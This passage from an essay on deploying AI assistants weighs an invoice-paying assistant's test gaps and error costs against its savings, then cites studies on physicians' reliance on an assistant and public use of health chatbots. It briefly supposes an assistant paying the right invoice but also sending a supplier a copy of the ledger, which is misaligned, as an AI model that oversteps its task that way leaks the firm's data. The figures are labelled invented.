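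The tests also can't cover behaviour that nobody thought to put in the table, such as an assistant paying the right invoice but also sending Acme a copy of the ledger. They don't cover requests unlike those in the sample, such as a new employee's hurried request about a foreign supplier. A cap on payment size would limit the damage in some of these cases, even if nobody foresaw them.

### The cost of doing without

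A firm that waits for complete proof will never use the assistant, and will miss out on the effort it could save. If finding and paying an invoice takes the owner 3 units of effort by hand and 1 with the assistant, the assistant saves 2,000 units over 1,000 requests. Twenty-three wrong payments at 40 units each come to 920 units. On these invented figures, the firm would be better off with the assistant unless it caused more than 50 additional wrong payments a year.

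An average like this is a poor guide when one mistake could close the firm. The firm can keep much of the saving by letting the assistant find the invoice and prepare the payment, and having a person release anything large or unusual.

In medicine, whether an assistant helps depends on who uses it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a test in which 46 dermatology physicians answered questions before and after seeing an assistant's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The assistant led them to correct 110 wrong answers but also to abandon 23 right ones. Withholding it would have prevented those 23 errors but also the 110 corrections, a tradeoff that helps some patients and harms others.

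Members of the public in Bean's trial got no such benefit from the 2024 models, so on that evidence withholding them would have done little harm. Withholding a better assistant now could do more harm, because people who can't use an assistant that asks about their symptoms may turn to a general chatbot that doesn't. About a third of adults already use AI for health advice, according to a poll cited in HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* (2026).
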